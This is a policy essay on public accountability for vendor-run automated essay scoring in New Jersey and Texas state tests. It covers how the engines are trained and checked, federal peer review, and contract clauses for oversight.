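# Public accountability for vendor AI in high-stakes government decisions

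## How a company's software comes to make a public decision

Public agencies in the United States buy software that scores school tests, checks benefit claims and rates public employees. The vendor, meaning the company under contract to the agency and any subcontractors, often runs the software as well as supplying it. Public accountability for such a system means that someone has to answer for its results and correct any that are wrong. It matters most where the software contributes to a consequential determination, which is an official decision that changes a person's rights, money, schooling or standing. The person affected did not choose the vendor and cannot switch to another.

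Very different parts of government have relied on outside software. Between 2013 and 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency used a contractor-built system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of claimants of fraud, most of them wrongly. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm from outside the state government to set weekly home care hours for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and many of them lost hours. Houston's school district rated teachers partly on scores that the software company SAS calculated from pupils' test results, using a formula the teachers could not inspect.

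State school testing reaches far more people than any of these. Federal law requires each state to test all its pupils in English and maths every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and once in high school, according to *Assessing the Assessments* (2026), a review of state bills by the education advocacy group All4Ed. Many of those tests include an essay, and in a growing number of states a machine scores it.

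### One essay, from keyboard to graduation result

New Jersey requires students to show proficiency in English and maths before they graduate, and in March 2026 it gave eleventh-graders a new version of its graduation test for the first time. The test is adaptive, so the computer picks harder or easier questions based on the student's earlier answers. The writing part works differently. According to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, each student writes one extended piece in a single session, and the rest of the test uses formats that a computer can mark against a key. The essay is therefore the test's only constructed response, meaning an answer the student writes out, whether a sentence or several paragraphs.

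The student types the essay into a platform run by Cambium Assessment, the state's vendor. The New Jersey Department of Education's *New Jersey English Language Arts and Mathematics Next Generation Statewide Assessment Program* (2024), the call for bids that led to the contract, requires the vendor to keep each essay for two years and then archive it where the department directs. The state owns the data throughout.

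An automated scoring engine is software trained on human-scored answers to predict the score a human would give, so human judgement enters before the student writes anything. Committees of New Jersey educators pick sample essays that mark each point on the scoring scale. Human scorers then rate a batch of real student answers, and the vendor fits the engine to their ratings. The New Jersey Department of Education told bidders in *Responses to Electronic Questions* (2024) that the training answers should come from New Jersey students, and that the vendor should afterwards change the engine only if its scores drifted or the rubric changed. The batch for 2026 came from practice tests that students took the previous October and November, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. The engine has to predict only two ratings, one for composition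 and one for conventions, on writing that the department's *Writing Rubrics for the NJSLA-A and the NJGPA-A* treat as a first draft.

In hybrid scoring, as testing companies call it, the engine scores every answer and human scorers also score a share. Routing rules decide which answers go to human scorers. A department spokesperson told Government Technology that the system flags "unusual" and "borderline" answers for human review. In many programmes, an unusual answer also gets a condition code, a label such as "too short", "copied" or "off topic", which can lead to either an automatic zero or a human reading.

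New Jersey also checks the engine itself by requiring human scorers to read 10% of the answers it has scored. The human and engine scores must match exactly at least 70% of the time and be within one point of each other at least 90% of the time, or the vendor must retrain the engine at its own expense. The department holds pairs of human scorers to the same standard. Specialists often also use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects agreement for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A perfect QWK is 1.

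The agency then adopts the score. Cambium delivers the final files, and a department official called the state contract manager must approve them before anyone sees a result. The New Jersey Department of Education told bidders to allow up to five business days for this approval. With roughly 100,000 students in a grade, an official has time to check totals, samples and strange patterns, but not to reread every essay.

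The state also decides what the score means. On August 5, 2026 the State Board of Education, whose members the governor appoints, adopted the passing mark for the new graduation test. *New Test, New Rules* (2026), a local news report from NJ21st, gives the mark as 450 in both subjects. A student who scores at or above the mark is "Graduation Ready", and one who scores below it is "Not Yet Graduation Ready". The New Jersey Department of Education released the score reports on August 17, according to its *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026), and districts then had thirty days to pass them on to parents. In English, 75.1% of students were graduation ready, and in maths, 60.3%.

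A public board voted on the passing score and a public official signed off on the file of scores, but ordinarily no public employee checked whether this particular essay deserved its score. In this sense, a company's software makes a public decision, even though the state's name is on the result.

A "Not Yet" does not by itself keep a student from getting a diploma. The student can retake the test, reach the required score on an approved alternative, or submit a portfolio of work that the school scores and the state reviews. The New Jersey School Boards Association's *NJDOE Provides Spring 2026 Graduation Assessment Updates* (2026) confirms that these alternatives stay open to the class of 2027. They take time, however, and the state had planned for as many as 15,000 portfolio appeals a year. Smaller consequences can also matter a good deal to a teenager. After human scorers raised some essay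 scores in Dallas, a few students avoided remedial English and one moved to a simpler track towards graduation, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (STAAR is the Texas state test).

The same essay also counts toward a school's results. New Jersey uses those results to identify schools and districts that need its support, and it uses growth figures from the lower-grade tests in teacher evaluations. Texas gives every school an accountability rating from A to F that depends largely on test scores. The Austin Chronicle reported in 2026 that the state had taken over four districts since the previous October because of low results. Arlington, a district near Dallas, asked for a second scoring by humans. In December 2025, 38 of its schools received higher scores, and in some cases a few points on a few essays raised a school's rating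 from F to D, a difference that state officials act on.

### Who owes what to whom

Congress requires states to test students. New Jersey's legislature passed its own testing statute, and the State Board writes the detailed rules and sets the passing marks. The state education department runs the programme and must show the US Department of Education that its tests meet the legal requirements for technical quality, a process called federal peer review. It passes much of that work to the vendor, which must write an annual technical report containing the evidence.

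Cambium, the prime contractor, answers to the department for delivering and scoring the test and reporting the results, including any work it subcontracts. It subcontracts the human scoring to Measurement Incorporated, a North Carolina company that recruits and trains the readers. Under the definitions in the call for bids, a subcontractor "has no legal relationship with the State, only with the Contractor". If a Measurement Incorporated reader makes a mistake, the department's remedy is against Cambium.

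Districts give the test and must keep it secure, a duty in the state's administrative code that one district quotes on its page *Standards, Assessment and Evaluation*. Districts also control access to rescoring, because the New Jersey Department of Education told bidders to accept requests only with the signature of a district's chief school administrator. The call for bids describes the rescoring process only for answers scored by humans, not for essays scored by the engine alone.

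Students are not parties to any of these agreements. The contract is between the state and Cambium, and each can enforce the other's promises. A student who must take the test has not agreed to or bought anything, and so ordinarily has no promise from Cambium to enforce. If Cambium releases wrong scores, the state may claim liquidated damages, which are sums the contract sets in advance for a defined failure, and deduct them from what it owes the company. None of that money is set aside for the students whose scores were wrong.

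The student does have rights against government and schools. FERPA, the federal law on the privacy of education records, lets families see those records. Due process, the constitutional duty to give notice and a fair chance to contest, applies when a government takes away a protected interest. To use either, a family has to know there is something to ask about. Speaking about machine scoring, Julie Borst of the advocacy group Save Our Schools New Jersey told Government Technology that many "parents have no idea this is a thing."

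An agency has the most leverage before it signs a contract. In *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (2026), a guide for state officials, Lorié and Dadey observe that vendors do most of the technical work, and that AI enters a testing programme through calls for bids or later requests to change the contract. New Jersey's experience suggests that a state with two bidders can insist on its terms before signing, but may lose a year doing so. Its first tender, in December 2023, drew two bids, and the state rejected both. The New Jersey Department of the Treasury's *I/M/O Bid Solicitation #24DPP00927* (2024), the decision on Cambium's protest, records that the company had entered "No Bid" for several required items. Cambium had argued that its existing bank of questions made some of the work unnecessary, including meetings where New Jersey educators would review questions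 for bias and choose the sample essays. The state cancelled the tender and issued a new call in October 2024, which Cambium won.

### How far machine scoring has spread

The resulting contract is worth $58.7 million over two years, and the first tests under it ran in spring 2026. New Jersey already relied heavily on machine scoring. Jeffrey Hauger, who directed the state's assessments from 2010 to 2018, told Government Technology that from about 2016 one human and one engine scored every piece of writing, and a second human read it if their scores were far apart. The department later stopped using human scorers for most essays, and by 2025 the engine alone scored about 90% of them. Cambium assumed in its proposal that humans would score 25% of answers, so the new test may involve more human scoring than the old one. Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a nonprofit consultancy, said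 he was comfortable with about 80% machine scoring.

State pilots began around 2000. In *States Testing Computer-Scored Essays*, Trotter (2002) described trials in Pennsylvania with about 30,000 students and a similar trial under way in Indiana. By 2014, West Virginia was using an engine on its state writing test (Education Week, 2014). Texas switched in December 2023. Its engine now scores every English-language essay first, and humans check about a quarter of them; the state estimates the saving at about $9.8 million. In New Hampshire, Cambium's engine scores most essays and 15 to 25% go to people. However, Gibson reported in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* that the state returned to human scoring for a year because nobody had trained the engine on its new prompts. Massachusetts also uses machine scoring, and in 2025 it had to deal with about 1,400 wrong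 scores.

Pearson's web page *Automated Scoring* lists thirteen states, including New Jersey, where Pearson held the contract before Cambium. Adding Texas, New Hampshire and Massachusetts makes sixteen, but the count is rough because Pearson's list is undated marketing material.

Most of these engines are not chatbots. New Jersey officials say Cambium does not use generative AI, the kind that writes new text, and Texas officials say the same of their engines. But Lorié and Dadey report that large language models now supplement the older scoring methods.

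### Four means of control

A government can hold a vendor's system to account in four main ways. One is contract terms, which are promises the vendor makes to the agency, backed by financial consequences or termination of the contract. New Jersey's retraining rule is an example of such a term.

An audit is an examination of how the system performs, and it is independent only if the examiner did not build, sell or buy the system and has no stake in the result. New Jersey requires an outside reviewer to verify the equating, the statistical step that keeps scores comparable across versions of a test. But the vendor must secure the reviewer, and the requirement does not cover the essay engine.

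Disclosure means giving the public, or the person affected, the information needed to judge the system. In June 2026 someone at a local news site requested the new tests' reliability data under New Jersey's public records law. The New Jersey Department of Education replied that the data did not exist yet because nobody had calculated them (*NJDOE OPRA Request W253184*, 2026). Six weeks later the State Board adopted the passing mark.

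An appeal lets the affected person, or someone acting for them, ask for a fresh decision. In testing that usually means a rescore.

People who study these systems disagree about which of the four safeguards to rely on most. Many measurement specialists hold that professional testing standards already control machine scoring, because a vendor has to document reliability and validity in a form that outside experts and federal reviewers can examine. Others favor the contract, arguing that an agency can demand almost anything before it signs and very little afterwards. A third group wants someone independent to test the system, because it trusts neither the vendor that sold it nor the agency that chose it. A fourth holds that a person whose schooling or income is at stake is owed reasons and a human decision, however accurate the system is on average.

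## The view that professional testing standards already control machine scoring

State education departments, testing companies and many measurement specialists believe their profession already has the tools to keep machine scoring accurate. Their argument starts with the fact that human scorers, the alternative, often disagree. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading tests, shows that two trained scorers gave the same essay the same mark for ideas, on a scale of 0 to 3, only 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the grade level.

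A scoring engine always gives identical answers the same score, and its makers can try it on thousands of answers before it scores a real test. Pearson, which sells the service, tells customers that machine scoring is as accurate as hand scoring. Lorié and Dadey make a narrower claim with better support. They say that well-built engines can agree with a human scorer as closely as two human scorers agree with each other, citing a 2013 comparison by Shermis and Hamner.

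*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) quotes Jake Kobersky, a spokesperson for the Texas agency, as saying that scoring essays by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The estimate of scorers is roughly what one would expect, since humans now read about a quarter of the answers. The dollar range is well above the saving of about $9.8 million that the state has also given, but the two estimates may not cover the same tests or years. Texas scored 9.7 million written answers in its spring 2024 reading tests alone, so even $20 million comes to no more than about $2 per answer. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a wrong score harms a student, which the agency's estimate leaves out.

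Supporters also deny that machine scoring removes people from the process. Lorié and Dadey argue that the danger is dependence on the machine. The less able people are to judge its output, the greater the threat to validity, meaning how well the evidence supports the conclusions a state draws from its scores. They count essay scoring as low dependence because experts choose the sample answers, score a large batch by hand and check quality throughout. That reasoning holds for the specialists inside the programme, but a principal or parent who receives only a score has no such means of judging it.

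### How Texas scores a written answer

Texas is a useful example because it has published more about its scoring engine than most states. In spring 2024 Cambium ran the engine, Pearson handled the human scoring, and agency staff directed both. The reading tests for grades 3 to 10 had 24 constructed responses in total, with two short answers and one essay in each grade. A scorer marks an essay from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. The final score is the sum of two scorers' marks, so an essay is worth up to 10 points. An essay that gets 0 for ideas also gets 0 for conventions.

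As in New Jersey, committees of educators choose the sample answers before the test, and human scorers must pass a qualifying exercise before they score anything, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). Cambium trains the engine on answers from field tests, which do not count towards anyone's result. For all eight essays in spring 2024, those answers came from 2022. Cambium used 70% of them to fit the engine, 15% to combine its parts and the remaining 15% to test it.

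Each essay engine consists of two models. One predicts the mark that the first human scorer would give, and the other predicts the second scorer's mark. Each produces a probability for every possible mark, and Cambium combines them into probabilities for the total. The chance of a total of 2, for example, is

P(total = 2) = P₁(0) × P₂(2) + P₁(1) × P₂(1) + P₁(2) × P₂(0)

where P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities. The engine reports whichever total is most likely. For short answers, Cambium trains both models on the final human score and uses a standard statistical method, logistic regression, to merge their results.

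Some answers do not fit a scoring scale, and the software uses nine condition codes to identify them. The agency and Cambium used data from spring 2023 to choose the codes and decide how to handle answers that receive each one.

| What the software detects | Result |
|---|---|
| A blank answer | Automatic zero |
| Only a refusal such as "I don't know", or only symbols | Automatic zero |
| More than 30 characters, mostly in Spanish | Automatic zero |
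| Too few words (for an essay, fewer than nine) | Automatic zero |
| Mostly the same text repeated | Automatic zero |
| An essay at least 80% copied from the passage, question or directions | Automatic zero |
| Many words that do not occur in the training answers | Human scorer |
| An essay with an odd score, such as a high mark for very few words | Human scorer |
| A statistical resemblance to answers that humans had labelled unscorable | Human scorer |

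The rule on Spanish applies to the English-language tests. Texas also gives a Spanish version, which only humans score.

In spring 2024, about 10% of essays (about 320,000) received an automatic zero, nearly all of them for being too short or copied. Most of those zeros are probably right, since an eight-word answer is not an essay, but the design does not have a human read them. In December 2023, however, the agency had told the public in a plain-language account that answers with condition codes go to trained human scorers, and it mentioned no exceptions.

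Cambium next sends a random 10% of answers to human scorers to check the engine. According to the agency's counts, this sample excludes answers that automatically received a zero, so the check cannot catch automatic zeros given by mistake.

Another statistical model estimates how likely each of the engine's scores is to match a human's, based on how often the engine matched humans on similar answers in the past. This estimate is the engine's "confidence." The tenth of answers with the lowest confidence also go to human scorers, and many of them are on the border between two scores.

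Human scorers do not see the engine's score. Two scorers read each essay sent for human scoring, and if their marks differ by more than a point, an expert decides the score. A second scorer reads one in four short answers, and an expert settles any difference. The score from human scoring is final.

Students took the tests between April 7 and April 19, 2024. A few days after testing closed, Cambium retrained every model on that spring's answers, using the part of the random sample that humans had already scored. The aim was to match how students were writing and how humans were scoring that year. Cambium then rescored all the answers. Answers that the new models flagged also went to humans, and any answer with a human score kept it.

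The retraining samples were small for some questions. For the tenth-grade essay, Cambium had 2,515 usable answers and fitted its models to about 1,760 of them. Those models then gave the final score to roughly 300,000 essays. Two human scorers had agreed on most of the retraining answers, so those answers were presumably easier to score than average. The Texas Education Agency says it wants to get human scores back sooner so that Cambium can retrain earlier.

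Counting automatic zeros, the engine alone decided 71.8% of the scores and humans decided 28.2%. The share read by a human ranged from 23.6% for tenth-grade essays to 37.5% for fifth-grade essays. Well over half of the answers humans scored were low-confidence ones.

### When the engine is good enough

In its December 2023 account, the agency said the engine must agree with human scorers as often as those scorers agree with one another, and its scores must have a similar distribution. The rules Cambium applied the next spring are more precise and a little looser. They use exact agreement, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and the standardized mean difference (SMD).

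QWK can be written as

QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

with each disagreement weighted by the square of the gap, so that a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. The SMD shows whether the engine is harsher or more generous than people overall:

SMD = (average human score − average engine score) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation here is a pooled measure of how widely the human and engine scores vary. An engine could agree with humans fairly often and still fail on SMD if most of its differences from the human scores went in the same direction.

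| Measure | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with humans | At most 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two humans | No rule |
| QWK with humans | At most 0.10 below the QWK between two humans | At least 0.70 |
| SMD | Between −0.15 and 0.15 | Between −0.15 and 0.15 |

The limits for essays are fixed because the final human score is the sum of two people's marks, so there is no second human total to compare it with. On the four-point scale for conventions, the limit on the standardized mean difference (SMD) allows the engine to score almost a quarter of a point lower than people on average. Cambium excludes answers with condition codes before calculating any of these figures.

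The agreement rule comes from a 2015 study by PARCC, a group of states that developed a shared test. The QWK and SMD limits come from a 2012 journal article by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. These are reasonable conventions of the testing industry, but they are not laws or regulations. Lorié and Dadey report that human scorers typically reach a QWK of 0.7 to 0.8 with each other on essay tasks, so a floor of 0.70 requires the engine to perform about as well as a weaker pair of humans.

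For short answers, the Texas standard for the engine depends on how often human scorers agree with each other. On one fourth-grade reading question in spring 2024, two humans gave the same score 67.9% of the time, so the engine could have passed at 62.7%. New Jersey's contract sets a fixed minimum of 70%, so it would have required the vendor to retrain the engine. Supporters of the Texas rule consider it fair on the grounds that no engine can meaningfully match people more closely than people match each other. For students, it means that a badly written question or rubric lowers the standard for the machine instead of being flagged as a problem.

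The agency applied the same limits separately to girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, students from low-income families, and students still learning English. During testing, it also received four daily reports, which covered routing, the engine's performance in the random sample, each reason for routing, and low-confidence answers. The agency reported that every question met the criteria on the full random sample.

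### Who checks from outside

The checks described so far are all run by the agency and its vendors. Supporters also point to three sources of outside control, beginning with the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish it jointly, and most testing programmes cite it. Under the *Standards*, whoever runs a test should gather evidence for each use of the scores. Lorié and Dadey add that the *Standards* treat fairness as a duty at every stage of testing, not only when someone interprets a score.

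The current edition of the standards dates from 2014, and a committee is revising it. Two of the committee's members belong to the consultancy where Lorié and Dadey work, according to the Center for Assessment's *Reflecting on 2025 and Looking Ahead to 2026*. The revision is overdue, especially for machine scoring. Lorié and Dadey report that Cambium has used language models in its engines since 2020, in versions that sort answers into score levels and do not write text. The associations cannot punish a state or company that ignores the standards.

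A technical advisory committee works more closely with the test. A state appoints this panel of outside measurement experts to review its methods, and its advice can change them. Cambium and the Texas Education Agency first tried hybrid scoring on answers from spring 2023. After seeing the results, the Texas committee recommended retraining the engine on each year's answers, and the agency did so. The public had less chance to comment. The agency reviewed the trial before it introduced machine scoring in December 2023, but its *Hybrid Scoring Resources Available* (2024), which told districts that the study was online, did not come out until March 2024. An agency may also decline its committee's advice.

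Federal peer review is different because it gives professional standards some legal force. According to the U.S. Department of Education's (2018) guide for states, reviewers look for evidence consistent with nationally recognised testing standards. A state submits its documents, and a team of experts, usually three, reads them separately and then meets. The Department screens the experts for conflicts of interest, and their names stay secret. The experts need not agree, and the Assistant Secretary for Elementary and Secondary Education makes the decision.

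The reviewers judge a state's procedures and documents but do not rescore essays or run the engine. Their approval does not mean that a test complies with civil rights law. Still, a state has reason to take them seriously. In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Education (2023) kept conditions on Texas's grant under Title I, the federal programme for schools with many low-income pupils, because the evidence for some of its smaller tests was incomplete. The missing evidence included how the state scored pupils with disabilities who could not take every part of an English-language test. Texas had thirty days to submit a plan.

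In the same letter, the Department approved the main Texas reading tests based on a review held in August 2022. The reviewers did not re-examine scoring, because Texas had met that requirement in an earlier round. Machine scoring began eleven months after the letter, so the federal approval Texas holds for these tests covers a period before the engine was scoring them.

Whether the switch called for a new review depends on how one reads the 2018 guide. A state must submit new evidence after a "significant" change, which the guide defines as one that changes the interpretation of test scores, such as replacing written answers with multiple-choice questions. The guide calls moving scorers' training online "inconsequential", and it has a middle category of "adjustments" that may or may not need review. None of its examples is a move from human to machine scoring. A state could argue that an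 engine built to imitate human scorers does not change what a score means, but one could answer that reviewers ought to check this. It is unclear whether Texas submitted the change, or whether the Department has examined it since.

### Federal oversight since 2025

One objection to this view is that most of the controls it relies on are advisory, and the one with legal force has weakened. The Department of Education lost about 1,700 employees in 2025, almost half its workforce, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. *Trump's Top K-12 Official* (Klein, 2026) reports that the administration is also moving key school programmes to other departments. The Education Department now runs its grant competition for state tests with the Labor Department.

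Meanwhile, All4Ed reports that the Department wrote to states in July 2025 inviting them to request waivers, including from the rules on testing. *See Which States Want Ed. Dept.'s OK to Change Testing* (Klein, 2026) reports that Education Secretary Linda McMahon was still urging states to apply the following spring. By August 2026 the Department had approved a series of waivers on federal funding and on how states judge school quality. EdTrust's *ESSA Waivers Done the Right Way* criticises many of them as harmful to disadvantaged students. The Center for Assessment, whose staff mostly support state testing, wrote that cuts and restructuring had reduced federal oversight and left states uncertain about "federal guardrails and capacity".

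Kirsten Baesler, who now decides peer reviews as Assistant Secretary, rejects the idea that standards are slipping. In *Trump's K-12 Leader*, Baesler (2026) wrote that the Department will not approve waivers that weaken transparency or make it harder for parents to see how schools perform. Her promise concerns the publication of results. She did not mention peer review, and a state can publish results clearly without anyone outside having examined how it produced them.

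The law still requires peer review, but it is unclear whether the panels have kept to their schedule since the cuts. The lack of an announcement from the Department would not show that they have, because it quietly halted the reviews in December 2012. Six months later, *Peer Review of State Assessments Put on Hold* (McNeil, 2013) reported that the halt had left fifteen states without federally approved tests until at least spring 2015. The Department resumed reviews in September 2015. New Jersey's case may soon show whether the process works now. By the guide's timetable, a state with new tests should submit evidence about six months after first using them and before using them again. New Jersey first gave its adaptive tests in spring 2026, so its evidence for the federally required grades is due before spring 2027.

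Supporters of professional control can fairly reply that federal review never kept the engine accurate from day to day. That review happens months after a new test and examines paperwork. The random sample, the human reading of doubtful answers and the daily reports find a failing model in time to fix it, and Texas ran all of these without waiting for a federal panel. Its advisory committee could only persuade, but it still improved the design. Neither the checks nor the committee's work depends on how many people the Department of Education employs.

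I find this convincing about accuracy in general but much less so about accountability. If peer review stopped, Texas could keep all of these safeguards, but it could also loosen a threshold or shrink the random sample, and no one outside could block the change. The figures also come from interested parties. Cambium applied the thresholds to its own engine, and the published report for 2024 appears to be largely Cambium's work, although the human scores in it came from Pearson. A careful agency can use professional standards to decide what to ask of its vendor, but it needs a contract to make the vendor comply. New Jersey put its retraining rule in its contract.

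## The view that the contract should set the conditions

New Jersey can make Cambium retrain its scoring engine at the company's own expense because Cambium accepted that condition to win the work. People who favour contracts over professional standards want to secure every important safeguard this way. A company that wants a state's business has to accept the state's terms or leave the business to a rival, and an agency can write those terms without waiting for legislation.

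Purchasing rules also reach a large share of the systems in use. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes a 2023 statement by Senator Gary Peters that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors, and cites experts who think the share is higher in state and local government. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calls purchasing a "critical regulatory lever" that policymakers have neglected. They neglected it partly because, until December 2018, federal agencies generally had to choose the lowest qualifying bid, even for information technology, which kept them from paying extra for a more carefully checked system.

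*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) explains that the purchase of a machine learning system matters because its designer makes policy choices, deciding which errors are worse than others and how certain the system must be before it acts. The paper's main example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Wisconsin judges used it in sentencing. A defendant named Loomis challenged it all the way to the state's Supreme Court, but the courts could not establish how the software took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had deliberated about how the software should treat gender, and concluded that it had left the choice to the vendor.

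Scoring engines also contain choices of this kind. In Texas, a mostly copied essay automatically gets a zero. That rule is a policy about students, and the education agency settled it with Cambium before the test. A contract can require a vendor to involve the agency in such choices even when the agency would not think to ask.

Two sets of model clauses show what such a contract might contain. Rupp's *Artificial Intelligence and State Assessment Contracts* (2026), a brief from the Center for Assessment, offers more than a hundred sample clauses for state testing, which a department could attach to its main contract as an addendum. Rupp is not a lawyer, wrote part of the brief with the help of an AI tool, and tells states to have an attorney settle the wording. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are optional and written for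 public buyers of any kind in the European Union. They follow the EU's AI Act, which counts systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk.

### What the contract would require

Rupp's clause requires the vendor to give the state, at least once a year, an inventory of every AI component it uses, with each one's purpose, inputs, outputs and place in the process. Another clause adds components from other companies, with their versions and known limitations. The inventory keeps a state from discovering late that software has been doing work the state thought people did. The list of outside components is especially useful where, as in New Jersey, the state can question only the prime contractor.

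The vendor must test each component before it affects a score, using measures and thresholds the parties agreed on in advance. Rupp also wants results for separate groups of students. If the gaps between groups exceed the agreed limits, the vendor must notify the state and propose a remedy, which can include switching the component off. The European clauses let the buyer insist on a test in its own environment. A duty like this stops a vendor from using an untrained engine, which New Hampshire avoided by returning to human scoring for a year.

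Neither text gives specific figures. Rupp leaves the thresholds to each state and writes "X business days" in place of a deadline. The European annex on accuracy contains only a heading and an instruction to describe the required levels. New Jersey's retraining rule, which sets fixed rates of agreement, shows what a completed version looks like. If a state signs the clause without such figures, nobody can test whether the vendor has kept its promise.

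Rupp would require the vendor to get written approval before making any "foundational change" that materially affects scoring. The term covers changes to the model's design, training data or operating thresholds, and to where it runs. Otherwise a company could replace the scoring engine between testing seasons, or during one, and the state might notice only when scores changed.

This requirement could be demanding. In Texas, an official would have had to approve the models Cambium retrained in 2024 within the few days before final scoring, because new training data is a foundational change by Rupp's definition. Agency staff could have managed this because they were directing the work, but an official in a state with a smaller team might sign without a careful review.

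The European clauses would probably be less strict about the same event. They require a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", which excludes any change that the vendor foresaw in its original assessment. A vendor that had listed yearly retraining in that assessment could therefore retrain the system without a new one.

Rupp's sample clauses conflict on this point. Some require approval in advance, but one asks the vendor only to notify the state within some number of days after deploying or modifying a component. Rupp presents some of the samples as variations and advises states to check for contradictions before they publish a call for bids. A state that copied both kinds of clause would make it easy for its vendor to argue that the weaker one applies.

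Under Rupp's human review clause, AI recommendations that affect scoring may not be "the sole basis for any high-stakes decision". How much this requires depends on what counts as the decision. If the decision is an essay's score, Texas would have breached the clause in spring 2024, when most scores came from the engine alone. If it is the graduation result, almost every programme already complies, because other answers count towards the total and an official approves the file. Rupp's clauses on scoring allow for answers that only a machine scores, which suggests the second, looser reading. A state that wants a person to read every automatic zero, or every essay that leaves a student just short of the passing mark, will have to write that into the contract.

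The European clauses focus on whether reviewers can do their job. Reviewers must be able to interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop the system. The vendor must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting an answer because it came from a machine. Rupp adds a rule that the vendor may not penalise staff for reasonable, documented disagreement with the software.

Rupp defines an incident as an event in which an AI component departs materially from its documented design or expected performance, for instance by producing biased output or unexpected effects on scores. When scores may be affected, the vendor must notify the state in writing by a set deadline and describe the scope, the suspected causes and any interim fix. This is meant to stop a company from investigating quietly while districts place students based on wrong results. The clause is intended for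 events like the wrong scores in Massachusetts in 2025. However, the vendor has to report only to the state. It would help draft explanations for families, but no clause requires anyone to tell a particular family that its child's score was wrong.

Rupp would have the contract bar the vendor from using student essays to improve its general commercial products without written permission, and from sending them to outside AI services that the state has not approved. When the contract ends, the vendor would have to return, delete or irreversibly anonymise the data and certify that it has done so. Lorié and Dadey explain that a hosted model such as ChatGPT runs on servers that neither the vendor nor the state controls, so many testing projects adapt open-source models that they can run on their own machines. Privacy statutes already restrict some of these uses of data, but a contract gives the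 state its own remedy.

**Inspection.** Rupp asks for logs of what the system received, what it produced and what a human then did, along with enough documentation for a third party to replicate and review the scoring. The European clauses go further by letting the buyer audit the system once a year and after any substantial modification, interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. A supplier that does not repair the defects by the buyer's deadline is automatically in default. The buyer normally covers the supplier's reasonable costs, but owes nothing if the audit uncovers a breach. The buyer may appoint an independent auditor but does not have to, so an agency embarrassed by a purchase could inspect it privately and never publish the report.

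**Suspension and exit.** Rupp's clauses give the state the final say over whether AI scores anything at all. The sample wording on suspension is weaker, because it has the vendor withdraw a component "on a mutually agreed schedule". A state would most want this power during a failure in the middle of scoring, when it has no time to negotiate dates, so it would be better off without the phrase.

Leaving a vendor is also technically difficult because a replacement engine may be slightly harsher or more generous than the old one, so a school's results may rise or fall when nothing about its pupils has changed. Rupp therefore asks for plans to return to an earlier version and, where necessary, a period in which the old and new engines run side by side. The European clauses require the supplier to hand over its logs at the end of the contract and the data sets whenever the buyer asks, subject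 to exceptions that the parties agree. Whether a state can cancel in practice depends on these details, because in April it has a test to score and no other engine to use.

**Damages and indemnity.** Rupp's samples contain no clause on money. The European set includes an indemnity, in which the supplier promises to cover the other side's losses when an outsider brings a claim for infringement of intellectual property, data protection or "equivalent" rights. The clauses do not mention people whom the system misjudged, and they leave general liability to the main agreement. New Jersey's contract has liquidated damages, which are sums agreed in advance for a breach. Without either provision, the state would have to prove its losses in an ordinary claim for breach or pay for a mass rescore itself.

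### What governments require of themselves

The US government has written rules of this kind for its own purchases. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies on the president's behalf, issued two memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it. The administration mainly wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. When it announced the memoranda, the White House (2025) quoted the federal chief information officer's office, which blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for slow adoption.

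OMB's buying memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), replaced a 2024 version from the Biden administration. It applies to calls for bids from about October 2025 and to later renewals of existing contracts. Contracts must permanently forbid vendors to train commercially available AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. Most of the other provisions are less strict. Agencies should test products in realistic conditions "where practicable", and OMB encourages them to obtain documentation that makes a system easier to explain. Agencies must also consider whether to make vendors disclose the AI they use while doing other work.

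The stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the primary basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on, for example, someone's access to education, housing or employment. For these systems, Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* lists testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and public reporting of any waivers. Agencies had until April 2026 to make each system comply or shut it down, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

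The words "primary basis" give agencies considerable discretion. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency can thus avoid the extra duties by describing its software as an aid to a human decision. A state education department could describe an essay engine the same way, although the memoranda bind only federal agencies.

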